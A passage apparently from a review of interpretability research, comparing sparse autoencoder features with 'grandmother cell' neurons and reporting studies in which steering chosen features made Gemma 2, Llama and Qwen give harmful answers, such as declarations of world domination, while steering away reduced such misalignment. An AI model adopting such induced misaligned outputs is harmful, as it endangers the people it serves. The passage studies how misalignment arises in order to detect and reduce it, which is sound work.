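As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from those that had become more active after bad training. At the best strength for each feature, random features made 0.06% to 0.20% of answers harmful on average in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The chosen features had a slight advantage because promising features were tested at extra strengths, but this could hardly explain why some individual features in Gemma 2 made more than 30% of answers harmful.

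Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four Llama features that worked, and one from Qwen, in a 2025 study that selected features differently. Both studies used the same dictionaries for these two models, so the overlap supports the claim that these features have the effect but does not show that another dictionary would contain them. The results for GPT-4o and the Gemma models, which came from other dictionaries, suggest that the general finding does not depend on a single dictionary.

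The same experiments show that descriptions and correlations reveal little about a feature's effect. All the candidates had suitable descriptions, but only 20% produced harmful behaviour. The features whose activity had risen most after bad training were no more likely to do so than the others. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) likewise uses changes in activity only to find candidates, which must then pass a causal test.

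Some features can both produce and reduce misalignment, but a feature that does one well does not always do the other well. Three Gemma 2 features could each make the model misbehave. One produced declarations of world domination, another rigid rules about gender, and the third calls to mass action. In models misaligned by each of three kinds of bad training, steering away from the world-domination feature brought the rate of harmful answers close to 1%. But the features that most strongly produced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a feature reduces misalignment best when it produces it in the same way as the bad training did.

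### Comparison with removing neurons

There is better evidence about the effects of features than about those of grandmother cells. Thomas and French relied on an experiment that removed selective neurons from a data set, which could show only that other neurons carried the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from a working network and saw what its later layers could no longer do. Anyone with access to an open model can ablate a feature on every token, whereas nobody has silenced every neuron that responds to a particular person.

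Both experiments nevertheless suggest that a selective neuron or feature is not necessarily important. The monkeys' category could still be read from the recordings without the most selective neurons, and GPT-2 lost little without its unstable features, many of which respond to narrow patterns. Language models described 39% of the unstable features as responding to fragments of words, compared with 11% of the stable ones. But many stable features are also selective, responding to a single word or a tight group of synonyms, so stable features are not the counterpart of broadly tuned neurons.

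A brain can reorganise after neurons are silenced, as happened in the zebra finches that recovered their song. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so its later layers cannot learn to compensate. But they can still use other features that already carry the information, so a null result from one ablation is weak evidence.

### Whether better tests rescue the claims

Defenders of single features can reply that the failures concern averages and poor tests, and that some features pass stricter tests. The description of the Gemma 3 feature matches what activates it, and the feature has a strong effect that matches the description. The Arabic-script feature passed similar checks and also had a close counterpart in a separately trained model, so features like these are not artefacts of lenient scoring.

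This reply works for the features that researchers have tested, but it changes the localist claim from "one feature shows its meaning" to "some features do, once a researcher has checked them on new texts, compared them with random directions and looked for narrower features that have absorbed part of the concept". The last check requires reading other features. Even when steering succeeds, for example when adding a direction makes a model malicious, it does not show that the feature is active whenever the model is malicious for other reasons.

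Another reply is that features work together, so one alone shouldn't be expected to do much. Korznikov and colleagues tested a version of this by classifying text with the best five features instead of the best one. The trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%, which the researchers took as evidence against the reply. But the reply may still be partly right, because in three of the four comparisons on Gemma, the trained SAE's lead in accuracy was larger with five features than with one. In the middle layer, for example, it grew from 3 percentage points to 5 for the SAE in the table.

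Five features chosen for a classification task are also a weak test of whether the model uses features jointly. A direct test would ablate features separately and together, as in the example with A and B. With 300 active features on a token, there are 44,850 pairs to try, and absorption or sharding could involve more than two features. Researchers can reduce the number of pairs by starting with features that have similar directions or that rarely occur together.
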